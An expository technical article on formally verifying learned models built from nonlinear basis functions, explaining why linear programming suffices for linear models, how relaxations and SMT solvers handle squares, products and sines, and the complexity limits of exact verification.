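# Verifying Learned Models with Nonlinear Basis Functions: Why Linear Programming Fails and How SMT Solvers Cope

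## Models built from basis functions and the question a verifier asks

A basis-function model applies fixed functions to its inputs, such as a product, a square or a sine, and adds the results together with learned weights. It can follow curved relationships that a linear model misses, and it is nearly as easy to fit. Formally verifying such a model means proving that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated region. For a linear model, a standard optimisation method called linear programming can check this quickly. But a linear program cannot exactly represent a model that contains squares or sines. The usual alternative is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic conditions can be true.

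### The model and how to fit it

The core inputs x = (x1, …, xn) are the original variables that the model receives. From them it computes

f(x) = w0 + Σ wk·φk(x), with k running from 1 to K.

Each φk is a basis function, meaning a fixed function of the core inputs, and the value it takes on a given input is a feature. Fitting changes only the weights w0, …, wK. The common choices look like this, written for a single core input x where one is enough:

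| Basis function | Formula | Chosen before fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Monomial | x1ᵃ · x2ᵇ · … | the powers a, b, … |
| Step | 1 if a < x ≤ b, otherwise 0 | the cutpoints a and b |
| Spline term | max(x − c, 0)ᵈ | the knot c and the degree d |
| Gaussian bump | exp(−(x − c)² / h²) | the centre c and the width h |
| Sine | sin(ω·x) | the frequency ω |

Monomials are the textbook case, but their number grows fast. Six core inputs give 27 monomials up to degree two, excluding the constant, and 83 up to degree three. Polynomials also reach extreme values away from the origin (University of Edinburgh course notes, *Linear regression*). Splines are less prone to this. A spline is a chain of polynomials that join smoothly at points called knots. Song (2026), in *Basis Functions & Regression Splines*, builds it from the terms in the table, each of which is zero before its knot and bends the curve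 after it. For example, with the features x, max(x − 2, 0) and max(x − 5, 0), the slope is w1 up to x = 2, then w1 + w2 up to x = 5, then w1 + w2 + w3. A Gaussian bump affects the output mainly near its centre. With several core inputs, the squared distance to the centre replaces (x − c)². A sine suits angles and other repeating quantities.

All these models are linear in their weights and, in general, nonlinear in their core inputs. In w0 + w1·x + w2·x², for example, doubling the three weights doubles the output, but doubling x quadruples the last term. Fitting adjusts only the weights, so it can use ordinary least squares. One computes every feature for every training example, puts the values into a matrix Φ with one row per example (plus a column of ones for w0), and finds the weights w that minimise ‖Φw − y‖², the total squared difference between the model's outputs and the observed outputs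 y. The squares and sines are computed before fitting starts, so code for linear regression works unchanged, as the University of Edinburgh notes point out.

The fitting problem is linear only if the basis functions stay fixed, an assumption stated explicitly in TU Delft's *Linear Basis Function Models*. The fitting procedure therefore can't move the centre of a bump or change the frequency of a sine, and someone has to pick the functions by hand. In *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems Part II*, from a course at the 2019 Marktoberdorf summer school, Rüdiger Ehlers of Clausthal University of Technology says that the computation grows with the cube of the number of features but only in proportion to the number of data points, and that too many basis functions often lead to overfitting.

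A model small enough to work out on paper will be useful. Suppose there are three training points: output 0.5 at x = 0, output 0.25 at x = 0.5, and output 0.5 at x = 1. With the features x and x², three weights have to meet three equations, and the only solution is

f(x) = x² − x + 0.5.

Real models of this family are larger but of the same kind. In *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) teach engineers to recover equations of motion from measurements this way. The method starts with a library of candidate functions, typically polynomials, with trigonometric terms added if needed. It gives each candidate a weight by least squares, deletes every candidate whose weight falls below a threshold, and repeats the fit on the rest until the selection stops changing. One of their cases is a four-rotor drone,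 whose equations contain products of rotation rates and products of sines and cosines. A controller can use the fitted model to predict the system's behaviour and plan ahead, so a bad prediction can lead to a bad plan, even in states the system rarely visits.

### From a requirement to a counterexample query

Verifying a learned model can be useful even without a complete specification. Ehlers (2019) notes in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems* that engineers would hardly need to learn a model from data if they could write down exactly what it should do, but that they often know part of the specification. His example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that issues one of five advisories. Nobody has a short formula for the right advisory in every situation, but when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, only one of the five is acceptable, and a verifier can check that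 the model issues it.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form of the verification problem that also applies to basis-function models. Given a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier must prove that the model's output f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no program can check them one at a time. Instead, the verifier checks whether a counterexample exists, meaning an x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y. If it finds one, anyone can run the model on that input to see it fail. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in X.

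For the small example, let the region be 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the requirement f(x) ≥ 0.2. The query looks for an x with

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x² − x + 0.5 < 0.2.

There is none, because completing the square gives f(x) = (x − 0.5)² + 0.25, which never drops below 0.25. Since the answer is known, the example is useful for checking any method.

Testing, by contrast, evaluates the model on a finite sample, which can refute a requirement but rarely prove one. For example, the model meets the tighter requirement f(x) ≥ 0.26 at x = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but violates it everywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the region. Samples prove something only together with a bound on how much f can change between them. In the small example, the slope never exceeds 1 in size, every point of the region is within 0.05 of one of the eleven grid points 0, 0.1, …, 1, and the lowest value on that grid is 0.25. So f(x) ≥ 0.25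 − 0.05 = 0.2 everywhere, and the original requirement holds. Finding good bounds for a complicated f is already verification work.

High test accuracy may not make serious violations unlikely. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) examines models that predict whether an earthquake will push the ground sideways towards a free face, such as a river bank. The models learned from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One of them, an explainable boosting machine, adds up step functions of one or two inputs, so once trained it is a basis-function model. It classified 80.1% of the test sites correctly. One requirement stated that a site more than 2.5 km from the nearest free face, with peak ground acceleration below 0.35 g, should not be classified as endangered. The SMT solver found a counterexample at 2.52 km and 0.33 g, where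 the model gave a 53% probability of spreading. Only four training observations lay in that region, so an accuracy score could hardly have revealed the fault. The model also violated the other three requirements, and so did a boosted-tree model with 82.5% accuracy.

Kumar then retrained the boosting machine so that each input could push the prediction only in the physically sensible direction. The solver now proved the distance requirement, so three of the four requirements held. Accuracy fell to 67.2%. Kumar chose the thresholds for this one dataset, so the count of violations is not a general failure rate. But it does show that a model with a respectable test score can still violate requirements where there is almost no data.

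### The vehicle collision task

A harder example comes from the third part of Ehlers's course, *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems Part III* (2019). Two vehicles follow curved paths at different speeds, and a regression model predicts the smallest distance between them from six core inputs. The task goes back to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which trained a network on 3,000 simulated cases with circular vehicles, but only to classify them as colliding or not. That paper scaled the two rotation speeds to between −1 and 1 and everything else to between 0 and 1. In the 2019 course's regression data, the minimum distance is 9.26 in one case and 322.64 in another.

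The verification question starts from one recorded situation and widens it into a region:

| Core input | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | relative position, X direction | 0 to 0.2871866775226 |
| x2 | relative position, Y direction | 0 to 0.50724176367 |
| x3 | speed of the second vehicle | 0.05 to 0.121540046988 |
| x4 | starting direction of the second vehicle | exactly 0.58023977559 |
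| x5 | rotation speed of the first vehicle | 0.2 to 1 |
| x6 | rotation speed of the second vehicle | −1 to −0.268581840689 |

Five inputs vary and one is fixed, so the region is a five-dimensional box with the recorded situation at one corner. In this box, the second vehicle is moving, but no faster than in the recorded case, and both vehicles turn at least as sharply. The model must predict no collision anywhere in the box. For a model that outputs a distance, a counterexample is a point in the box where the predicted distance is small enough to count as a collision. An equivalent approach is to minimize the predicted distance over the box, as Ehlers does for the purely linear version.

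To make the model more expressive, Ehlers suggests basis functions such as x1, x2·x3 and sin(x1). A model with just these three would read

f(x) = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2·x3 + w3·sin(x1).

Least squares fits the model as easily as before, but testing it over the whole box is harder. Trying ten values for each of the five varying inputs takes 100,000 combinations, and trying a hundred takes ten billion, which still leaves gaps between the points. Ehlers reported a "massive scalability problem" when an SMT solver had to deal with the nonlinear features, even though the task looks small compared with verifying a neural network with thousands of nodes.

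### What the tools take in and what they return

A linear program (LP) consists of real-valued variables, a list of linear equations and inequalities over them, and a linear function to maximise or minimise. The standard form in Udell (2025) is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The solver returns values that satisfy all the constraints and optimise the objective. The NEOS Guide's *Linear Programming* names two cases in which no optimum exists: either the constraints contradict one another, or the objective can improve without limit. For example, a demonstration problem from Ehlers's course, with its whole-number constraint removed, is to maximise x1 + x2 subject to x1 ≥ 3, x2 ≥ 1, x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 2 and 5·x1 + 7·x2 ≤ 109. The optimum is 21.4, at x1 = 20.4 and x2 = 1. In verification, when the constraints describe the allowed region together with a broken requirement, a contradiction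 is the desired result because it means there is no counterexample.

An SMT solver takes in a formula that joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not", where the conditions belong to some theory, such as arithmetic over the real numbers. Ehlers gives the example x + y > 3, and x ≤ 2, and y ≤ 2, and (x < 2 or y < 2). Over the real numbers, x = 2 and y = 1.5 satisfy it. No integers do, because only x = y = 2 gets the sum above 3 and the last condition rules that pair out. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for the solver cvc5, explains that the main answers are "sat", for which the user can request satisfying values, and "unsat", which means that none exist. Sometimes the answer is "unknown". If the formula describes a counterexample, the values for a "sat" answer give an input on which the model fails, while "unsat" proves that there is no such input. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses the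 same scheme to check mathematical certificates that a control system is stable or safe. Neural network verifiers have their own query format, VNN-LIB, which handles nonlinear operations as of version 2.0, released in 2026 according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the requirement holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. They treat termination, the guarantee of finishing after finitely many steps, as a third property. A program that tests four points and then reports "holds" is unsound, as the tightened requirement on the small example showed. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless.

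Definitions of soundness and completeness vary. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine, and complete if it always delivers one or the other in finite time. A verifier that raises false alarms is therefore unsound under this definition, but incomplete under Liu and colleagues' older one. The older definition is more convenient for nonlinear arithmetic, because some solvers used there can raise false alarms even though their proofs are valid. Under either definition, soundness applies to the formula given to the solver and doesn't guarantee that the formula matches the running software and the actual vehicles.

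## Why linear programming works for a linear model and fails with nonlinear features

For a linear model, a single linear program can answer the counterexample query. Write the model as f(x) = w0 + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, describe the region by linear inequalities Ax ≤ b (a box is the simplest case), and let the requirement be f(x) ≥ t. To look for a counterexample, solve

minimise w0 + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn subject to Ax ≤ b.

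If the minimum is t or more, the requirement holds everywhere in the region. If it is lower, the x that attains it is a counterexample.

According to Ehlers, this is possible because the output depends linearly on the inputs, and linear constraints describe both the region and the violations of the requirement. A requirement that combines several linear conditions needs one LP per condition. Suppose the aircraft collision-avoidance system computes a linear score for each of its five advisories and issues the one with the highest score. Proving that it always issues a particular advisory takes four LPs, each comparing that advisory's score with one of the others.

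Minimizing a linear model over a box hardly requires a solver. For f(x) = 5 + 2·x1 − 3·x2 on the unit square, the minimum is 2, at (0, 1), where x1 is lowest because its weight is positive and x2 is highest because its weight is negative. A solver becomes useful when the inputs constrain one another. If x2 may not exceed x1 + 0.5, the point (0, 1) is no longer allowed, and the region has five corners: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). The model's values there are 5, 7, 4, 3 and 3.5, so the minimum is 3.

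Checking only the corners is enough to find the minimum of f. Every point of a bounded region with flat sides is a weighted average of its corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Because f is linear, its value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it can't be lower than the lowest corner value. The simplex algorithm, the usual method in practice, starts at one corner and follows edges that improve the objective until no edge does.

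The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Ehlers notes that every common variant of simplex takes exponential time on some family of problems, although such problems rarely come up. Khachiyan (1980), in *Polynomial algorithms in linear programming*, proved that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length in bits. As Bland, Goldfarb and Todd (1981) describe in *The Ellipsoid Method*, the method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and fits the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With five inputs, each step removes at least 8% of the volume. Eventually some centre satisfies every constraint, or the ellipsoid becomes too small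 to contain a solution. Bland and colleagues warned that a polynomial bound does not make a method fast in practice. Karmarkar's algorithm of 1984 improved on the ellipsoid method. According to Ehlers, it needs on the order of n^3.5·L arithmetic operations for n variables and L bits of input.

### The lost link between inputs and features

If each nonlinear feature gets its own variable, zk = φk(x), the model becomes w0 + w1·z1 + … + wK·zK, which is linear in z. But in verification, unlike in fitting, the input x is unknown, so each nonlinear equation zk = φk(x) has to hold as x varies.

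In the small example, f(x) = x² − x + 0.5 becomes z − x + 0.5 with z = x². The allowed points (x, z) form an arc from (0, 0) to (1, 1). No set of linear inequalities can describe this arc exactly, because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the straight line between them. Any inequalities that admit both ends of the arc therefore also admit (0.5, 0.5), which is not on the arc because 0.5² = 0.25. The same argument applies to every feature that is not linear over the region, though with more inputs the arc becomes a curved surface.

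*Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same obstacle in systems that change over time. The paper models a system's motion as a linear function of many features, called observables, and aims to prove that the system never enters an unsafe state. Existing methods for linear systems can handle thousands of variables, but they expect a starting region with flat sides, and the observables can turn such a region into a curved one. If the starting and unsafe regions have linear descriptions, the only nonlinear constraint in the query is the one that relates the observables to the starting state.

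### Two shortcuts that fail

Checking only the corners is enough for a linear model, but it can miss violations when the features are nonlinear. In the small example, f is 0.5 at both corners, x = 0 and x = 1, but its minimum is 0.25, at x = 0.5. The requirement f(x) ≥ 0.3 therefore holds at both corners but fails everywhere between about x = 0.28 and x = 0.72.

The corner check is correct for some nonlinear models. *A second-order cone representable class of nonconvex quadratic programs* (Dey and Khajavirad, 2025) uses the fact that a concave function (one that bends downwards) reaches its minimum over the unit box at a corner, as does a sum of products in which no input multiplies itself. With all inputs but one fixed, the function is straight or bends downwards in the remaining input, so moving that input to one of the two ends of its range does not raise the value. Repeating this for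 each input leads to a corner where the value is no higher than at the starting point.

The three-feature collision model, w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2·x3 + w3·sin(x1), passes this test if w3 is positive. The sine is concave over x1's range of 0 to 0.287, so the minimum is at one of the eight corners for x1, x2 and x3. If w3 is negative, the minimum may lie between corners. Even when checking the corners is enough, their number doubles with each input, so thirty inputs have more than a billion.

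The other shortcut keeps the LP but drops the constraint z = x². Since x² ranges from 0 to 1 as x does, the LP lets z take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of x, and minimises z − x + 0.5. It returns −0.5, at x = 1 and z = 0. This looks like a serious violation of the requirement f(x) ≥ 0.2, but it is a false alarm because no input has x = 1 and x² = 0.

This failure is less dangerous than a wrong approval. The LP still allows every genuine pair (x, x²), so the true minimum can't be lower than the LP's answer, and an answer of 0.2 or more would have been a proof. Bak and colleagues use this shortcut by computing an interval for each observable and solving the LP first. They call dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, only when the LP finds a possible violation.

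The time this saves depends on how close the system comes to the unsafe region, because crude bounds are enough when a requirement holds by a wide margin. One test system is a biological model with seven inputs and 104 observables. When the unsafe region was x4 ≤ 0.885, giving every query directly to dReal took 471 seconds. A refined version of the interval method, which also splits and narrows the box of starting states, took 0.59 seconds and never used dReal. With the limit at 0.903, closer to what the system can reach, dReal alone took 427 seconds and the refined method took 179.

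### Enclosing the curve with linear inequalities

Letting z vary freely is an extreme case of a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every real solution and some false ones. Better relaxations keep part of the link between x and z by enclosing the curve in linear inequalities. For z = x² with x between ℓ and u, there are two kinds:

- **Tangents, from below:** z ≥ 2a·x − a², for any chosen point a. This is (x − a)² ≥ 0 multiplied out.
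- **The chord, from above:** z ≤ (ℓ + u)·x − ℓ·u. This follows from (x − ℓ)(u − x) ≥ 0, which holds because both factors are at least zero.

The same construction works for any function that bends only one way over the interval. If the function bends downwards, the chord lies below it and the tangents lie above it. In the collision box, for instance, sin(x1) lies between 0.986·x1 and x1. These bounds are close because the box is so narrow in the x1 direction that the sine is almost a straight line.

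A product z = x1·x2 needs bounds on both inputs, ℓ1 ≤ x1 ≤ u1 and ℓ2 ≤ x2 ≤ u2. Vigerske (2025), in *An Introduction to Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs*, derives linear inequalities by multiplying such bounds together. For a product this gives four, which take their name from McCormick (1976), in *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*:

| Product of two bounds | McCormick inequality |
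|---|---|
| (x1 − ℓ1)(x2 − ℓ2) ≥ 0 | z ≥ ℓ1·x2 + ℓ2·x1 − ℓ1·ℓ2 |
| (u1 − x1)(u2 − x2) ≥ 0 | z ≥ u1·x2 + u2·x1 − u1·u2 |
| (u1 − x1)(x2 − ℓ2) ≥ 0 | z ≤ u1·x2 + ℓ2·x1 − u1·ℓ2 |
| (x1 − ℓ1)(u2 − x2) ≥ 0 | z ≤ u2·x1 + ℓ1·x2 − ℓ1·u2 |

When both inputs run from 0 to 1, these reduce to z ≥ 0, z ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, z ≤ x2 and z ≤ x1.

More complicated features break down into simple steps, each with its own linear bounds. For example, a Gaussian bump exp(−(x − c)²/h²) becomes s = (x − c)² followed by z = exp(−s/h²). Vigerske notes that many global optimisation solvers rewrite formulas this way.

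The enclosure is tighter when the box is smaller. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit*, a 2026 paper on setting prices, points out that the McCormick error vanishes as either input's interval shrinks to a point. The error is largest at the centre of the box, where it equals a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. For x2·x3 in the collision box, this maximum error is about 0.009, while the product itself is about 0.022 at the centre. Halving both intervals cuts the maximum error to a quarter but leaves four boxes to check.

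In the small example, setting both factors of the product to x gives z ≥ 0 and z ≥ 2x − 1, the tangents to x² at 0 and 1, and z ≤ x, the chord between those points. Adding the tangent at 0.5, z ≥ x − 0.25, tightens the lower bound.

| Constraints on z | Minimum of z − x + 0.5 | Where the LP attains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 | −0.5 | x = 1, z = 0 |
| z ≥ 0, z ≥ 2x − 1, z ≤ x | 0 | x = 0.5, z = 0 |
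| the same, and z ≥ x − 0.25 | 0.25 | any x from 0.25 to 0.75, z = x − 0.25 |

With the first three inequalities, the bound rises from −0.5 to 0, which is still below 0.2, so the false alarm remains. The extra tangent raises the bound to the true minimum, which proves the requirement. This tangent was easy to choose because the answer was already known. An SMT solver can add such tangents automatically at the points where the LP gives a wrong answer.

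Tangents alone can't always close the gap. Take f(x) = x³ − x² on the same interval, where the true minimum is about −0.148, at x = 2/3. Minimising f drives the variable for x³ down, and enough tangents can hold it arbitrarily close to its curve. It also drives the variable for x² up to the chord, and no valid linear inequality in x and that variable can cut below the chord, because both ends of the chord lie on the curve. The LP therefore effectively minimises x³ − x, whose minimum is about −0.385. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and drawing a new chord in each half improves the bound to about −0.207.

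A relaxation can also lose the links between features. *On the convexification of a bilinearly constrained set with a common variable*, a paper from 2026, explains that the McCormick inequalities are the tightest possible for one product over a rectangle, but can miss relations between several products that share inputs. Consider

f(x) = x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3 − x1 − x2 − x3

with all three inputs between 0 and 1. The minimum is at a corner, since no input multiplies itself, and the eight corners give −1. The McCormick LP returns −1.5, with every input at 0.5 and every product at 0. Each of these products is acceptable on its own: the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have product 0, and their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). But three inputs that are each 0 or 1 can't all differ from one another. Dey and Khajavirad list an inequality that captures this fact, x1 + x2 + x3 − z12 − z13 − z23 ≤ 1, where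 z12 stands for x1·x2 and so on. Adding it brings the bound up to −1.

*Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) compares the range of outputs that the McCormick inequalities allow at a given point with the range under the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the whole surface. The McCormick range is less than twice as wide if all the products have positive weights, an earlier result that the paper cites. If every pair of the n inputs is multiplied together and the weights are +1 or −1 at random, the McCormick range is almost certainly at least √n/4 times as wide once n is large, which is a factor of ten at 1,600 inputs. But the McCormick range is exact whenever the products form no loop. For example, the products x1·x2 and x2·x3 form a chain, and adding x1·x3 closes it into a loop.

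In principle, an LP or another convex optimisation over the convex hull would give the exact minimum, but Vigerske says that nobody can construct the hull explicitly in practice. Dey and Khajavirad call an explicit description an open question even for all the squares and products of three inputs in the unit box. They also discuss semidefinite programming, which extends LP with a type of curved constraint. These constraints and the McCormick inequalities together describe the hull exactly for two inputs but not for three.

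### Convexity matters more than linearity

A model can be nonlinear and still easy to verify. The mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar wrote in 1993 that the "great watershed" in optimisation is between convexity and nonconvexity rather than between linearity and nonlinearity, as quoted on a University of Waterloo web page. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If a point on such a graph is lowest among its neighbours, it is also lowest overall.

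The small example is convex, so its minimum is at x = 0.5, where its slope 2x − 1 is zero. With more inputs, a quadratic model has the form xᵀQx + cᵀx plus a constant, where the symmetric matrix Q holds the weights of the squares and products. The model is convex if Q has no negative eigenvalue, which means that the model doesn't bend downwards in any direction. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan (1980) showed in *The polynomial solvability of convex quadratic programming* that a convex quadratic function can be minimised in polynomial time under linear constraints. One negative eigenvalue is enough to lose that guarantee, according to *A Study of Piecewise Linear-Quadratic Programs* (2017).

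Whether a model is convex depends on its weights as well as its features. An x² term bends upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative, so a sum with mixed signs can bend both ways. The product x1·x2 bends upwards along the line x1 = x2 and downwards along x1 = −x2. Adding squares can compensate for this, but only if their weights are large enough relative to the product's. For example, x1² + x1·x2 + x2² is convex, but x1² + 3·x1·x2 + x2² is not. Ordinary least squares does not constrain the fitted model to be convex. For a quadratic, the eigenvalues of Q show whether the model is convex, concave or neither. For polynomials of degree four, deciding whether the function is convex is hard in general, as the title of *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (2010) indicates.

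The direction of the requirement also matters, because a convex model may have a lower limit that is easy to prove and an upper limit that is not. Proving that f never falls below a limit means minimising f, which is easy if f is convex. Proving that f never exceeds a limit means maximising it, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. The small example has only two corners, both giving 0.5, but with thirty inputs there are again about a billion corners to check.

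For a nonconvex model, an ordinary optimiser may stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. That point can be a real counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists, because a proof needs a lower bound on the global minimum. Vigerske illustrates the problem by packing circles into the smallest possible rectangle. On a small instance, two local solvers started from four different arrangements and returned areas between 348.6 and 393.6. Global solvers took between 25 seconds and two minutes to prove that the smallest possible area is 327.9. With 20 circles, two global solvers could not finish within an hour. The best packing either found had an area of 792.7, and the best lower bound either proved was 335.4.

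## How hard exact verification is for each kind of feature

The counterexample query is NP-hard when the features include squares and products. It is probably harder with higher-degree polynomials, and for sines over an unlimited range, no algorithm can answer it in every case. These results are about exact answers for all models of a given type, so an individual fitted model may still be easy to verify.

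### Squares and products

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Subset sum is a standard NP-complete problem. Given positive whole numbers a1, …, an and a target b, does some subset of the numbers add up to exactly b? To turn this into a verification query, let every core input run from 0 to 1 and take the model

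f(x) = (Σ ai·xi − b)² + Σ xi·(1 − xi).

Neither part of f can be negative in this box. The sum Σ xi·(1 − xi) is zero only if every xi is 0 or 1, which selects a subset of the numbers. The square is zero only if the selected numbers add up to b. So f reaches 0 exactly when some subset sums to b, and a verifier that could always prove or refute f(x) > 0 would solve subset sum.

For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 with b = 8, multiplying out gives

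f(x) = 64 − 47·x1 − 79·x2 − 95·x3 + 8·x1² + 24·x2² + 35·x3² + 30·x1·x2 + 36·x1·x3 + 60·x2·x3.

This is an ordinary basis-function model with nine features. Since 3 + 5 = 8, the point (1, 1, 0) gives f = 0 and is a counterexample. For b = 7 there is no counterexample, because the possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. The minimum of f is then about 0.156, at (1, 0.8125, 0) and at (0, 0.1875, 1).

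Verification is hard even when it doesn't require telling zero apart from almost zero. If no subset sums to b, the sum misses b by at least 1 at every corner of the box. Closing that gap takes a total movement of about 1/a away from the corner, where a is the largest of the numbers, and each unit of movement adds at least 1/2 to Σ xi·(1 − xi). A short calculation shows that f stays above 1/(3a), so the requirement f(x) ≥ 1/(3a) is just as hard to verify.

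Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are large, because for small numbers a program can list every reachable sum. But models with small weights can be hard too. The maximum cut problem, which is also NP-hard, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Let xi be 0 or 1 depending on the group of point i. Then xi + xj − 2·xi·xj is 1 if the link between i and j crosses and 0 if it doesn't. Summing this over all links and reversing the sign gives a model with no squares, so its minimum over the unit box is at a corner, and that corner gives the best division. The three-input example for which the McCormick LP returned −1.5 instead of −1 is half of this model for a triangle, where at most two of the three links can cross.

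For a quadratic model over a box, the query is no harder than NP. At the minimum, each input is either at an end of its range or the model's slope in that input is zero, which for a quadratic is a linear equation. Once we know which inputs are at which ends, we can find the minimum with one LP. The difficulty is in choosing among the 3ⁿ combinations of "lower end", "upper end" and "in between" for n inputs.

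### Steps and hinges

A step or a hinge such as max(x − c, 0) is linear on each side of its threshold. Once a solver has chosen a side for every threshold, the query is a linear program. The solver therefore needs only linear arithmetic, but it has to split the query into cases, as many as 2ᵏ for k thresholds on different inputs.

Subset sum fits into this setting as well. Take the unit box, add the linear constraint Σ ai·xi = b to the region, and let the model be

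f(x) = Σ (xi − 2·max(xi − 0.5, 0)).

Each term rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so f is zero only where every input is 0 or 1. The query is NP-complete, as it is for neural networks built from hinges.

Without the linear constraint, this model would be easy to verify, because each term depends on one input and a verifier can minimise the terms separately. Steps that depend on two inputs make the problem hard even when the only constraint is a box. For example, a feature that is 1 when both x1 and x2 exceed 0.5 can replace the product x1·x2 in the maximum cut model. The explainable boosting machine in Kumar's earthquake study is a model of this kind.

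### Polynomials and splines

Constraints that combine real variables by addition and multiplication belong to the theory of nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA). Monomial features fall within it directly, and splines do once a case split fixes which polynomial piece applies. Alfred Tarski proved that this theory is decidable, meaning some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. His procedure covers every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" (Poonen 2012, *Undecidable problems*).

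The procedure works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement about an unknown x with an equivalent one that doesn't mention x. For example, some real x satisfies x² + p·x + q < 0 exactly when p² − 4q > 0. In the small example, a counterexample must satisfy x² − x + 0.3 < 0. Here p = −1 and q = 0.3, so p² − 4q = −0.2 and no counterexample exists.

A counterexample query needs only "there exists", so it belongs to a fragment called the existential theory of the reals. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the problems that are equivalent to this theory up to a polynomial-time translation. The problems that can be translated into it in polynomial time form the class ∃ℝ, read "exists R". ∃ℝ contains all of NP, because a formula can force a real variable to be 0 or 1. It lies within PSPACE, the class of problems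 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) describes its exact position between NP and PSPACE as "(wide) open".

Confining the inputs to a box does not make exact verification easier in general. Schaefer and colleagues include a theorem that deciding whether a polynomial p has a root with every variable between −1 and 1 is ∃ℝ-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class. This becomes a verification query if the model is f = p² and the requirement is f(x) > 0, because the counterexamples are then exactly the roots of p in the box.

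The obvious way to show that the query belongs to NP would be to write down a counterexample and check it. But a counterexample may need exponentially many digits. Consider eleven inputs between 0 and 1 and the model

f(x) = (x0 − 1/2)² + (x1 − x0²)² + … + (x10 − x9²)² + x10².

If f were zero, x0 would have to be 1/2, x1 1/4, x2 1/16, and so on down to x10 = 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. But the last term is zero only if x10 = 0, so f is always positive. Its minimum is below 10⁻⁶¹⁶, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. A program using this arithmetic could therefore report a counterexample to f(x) > 0 that doesn't exist. With a few more inputs, the minimum becomes so small that writing it in binary is impractical.

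The number of inputs matters more than the number of features. Schaefer and colleagues point out that quantifier elimination solves many of these problems in polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed. For polynomial models with five core inputs, the time therefore grows polynomially with the length of the formula. But the exponent rises with the number of inputs, so a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that a method is practical. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the best-known method of this kind, has a doubly exponential worst case.

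### Sines

Tarski's theorem fails for whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, whether p(x) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. This settled Hilbert's tenth problem. The result carries over to real inputs if the features can single out the whole numbers, and sin(πx) does so because it is zero at the whole numbers and nowhere else. The expression

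p(x)² + Σ sin²(πxi)

therefore reaches 0 for some real x exactly when p has a whole-number root.

This expression can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. For instance, x1² = 2·x2² has no solution in positive whole numbers. But x2 = 70 and x1 ≈ 98.995 satisfy the equation, and x1 is so close to 99 that the sine terms add up to only 0.00025. Larger numbers come closer still. Poonen sketches a version of Daniel Richardson's 1968 theorem that avoids this problem with the model

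L(x) = −2 + 4·p(a, x)² + G(a, x)·Σ sin²(πxi).

Here a is a whole number that selects one equation from a family, and G is a positive polynomial. If the equation has a whole-number solution, L equals −2 there. If it has none, G grows fast enough to keep L above 1 everywhere, even at points that nearly solve the equation. No algorithm can decide, for every a, which case holds.

Expanding L gives a basis-function model whose features are monomials and monomials times squared sines. The number a affects only the weights. So for this fixed set of basis functions, no program can always decide from the weights whether the output stays above 1, even though the two possibilities differ by a wide margin.

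Miklós Laczkovich later showed that sin(xi) can replace sin(πxi), so the result doesn't need π. One input is also enough if the features may contain sines within sines. Replacing the inputs x1, x2, … with x·sin(x), x·sin(x³) and so on works because, as x runs over the real numbers, these values come arbitrarily close to every combination of the original inputs.

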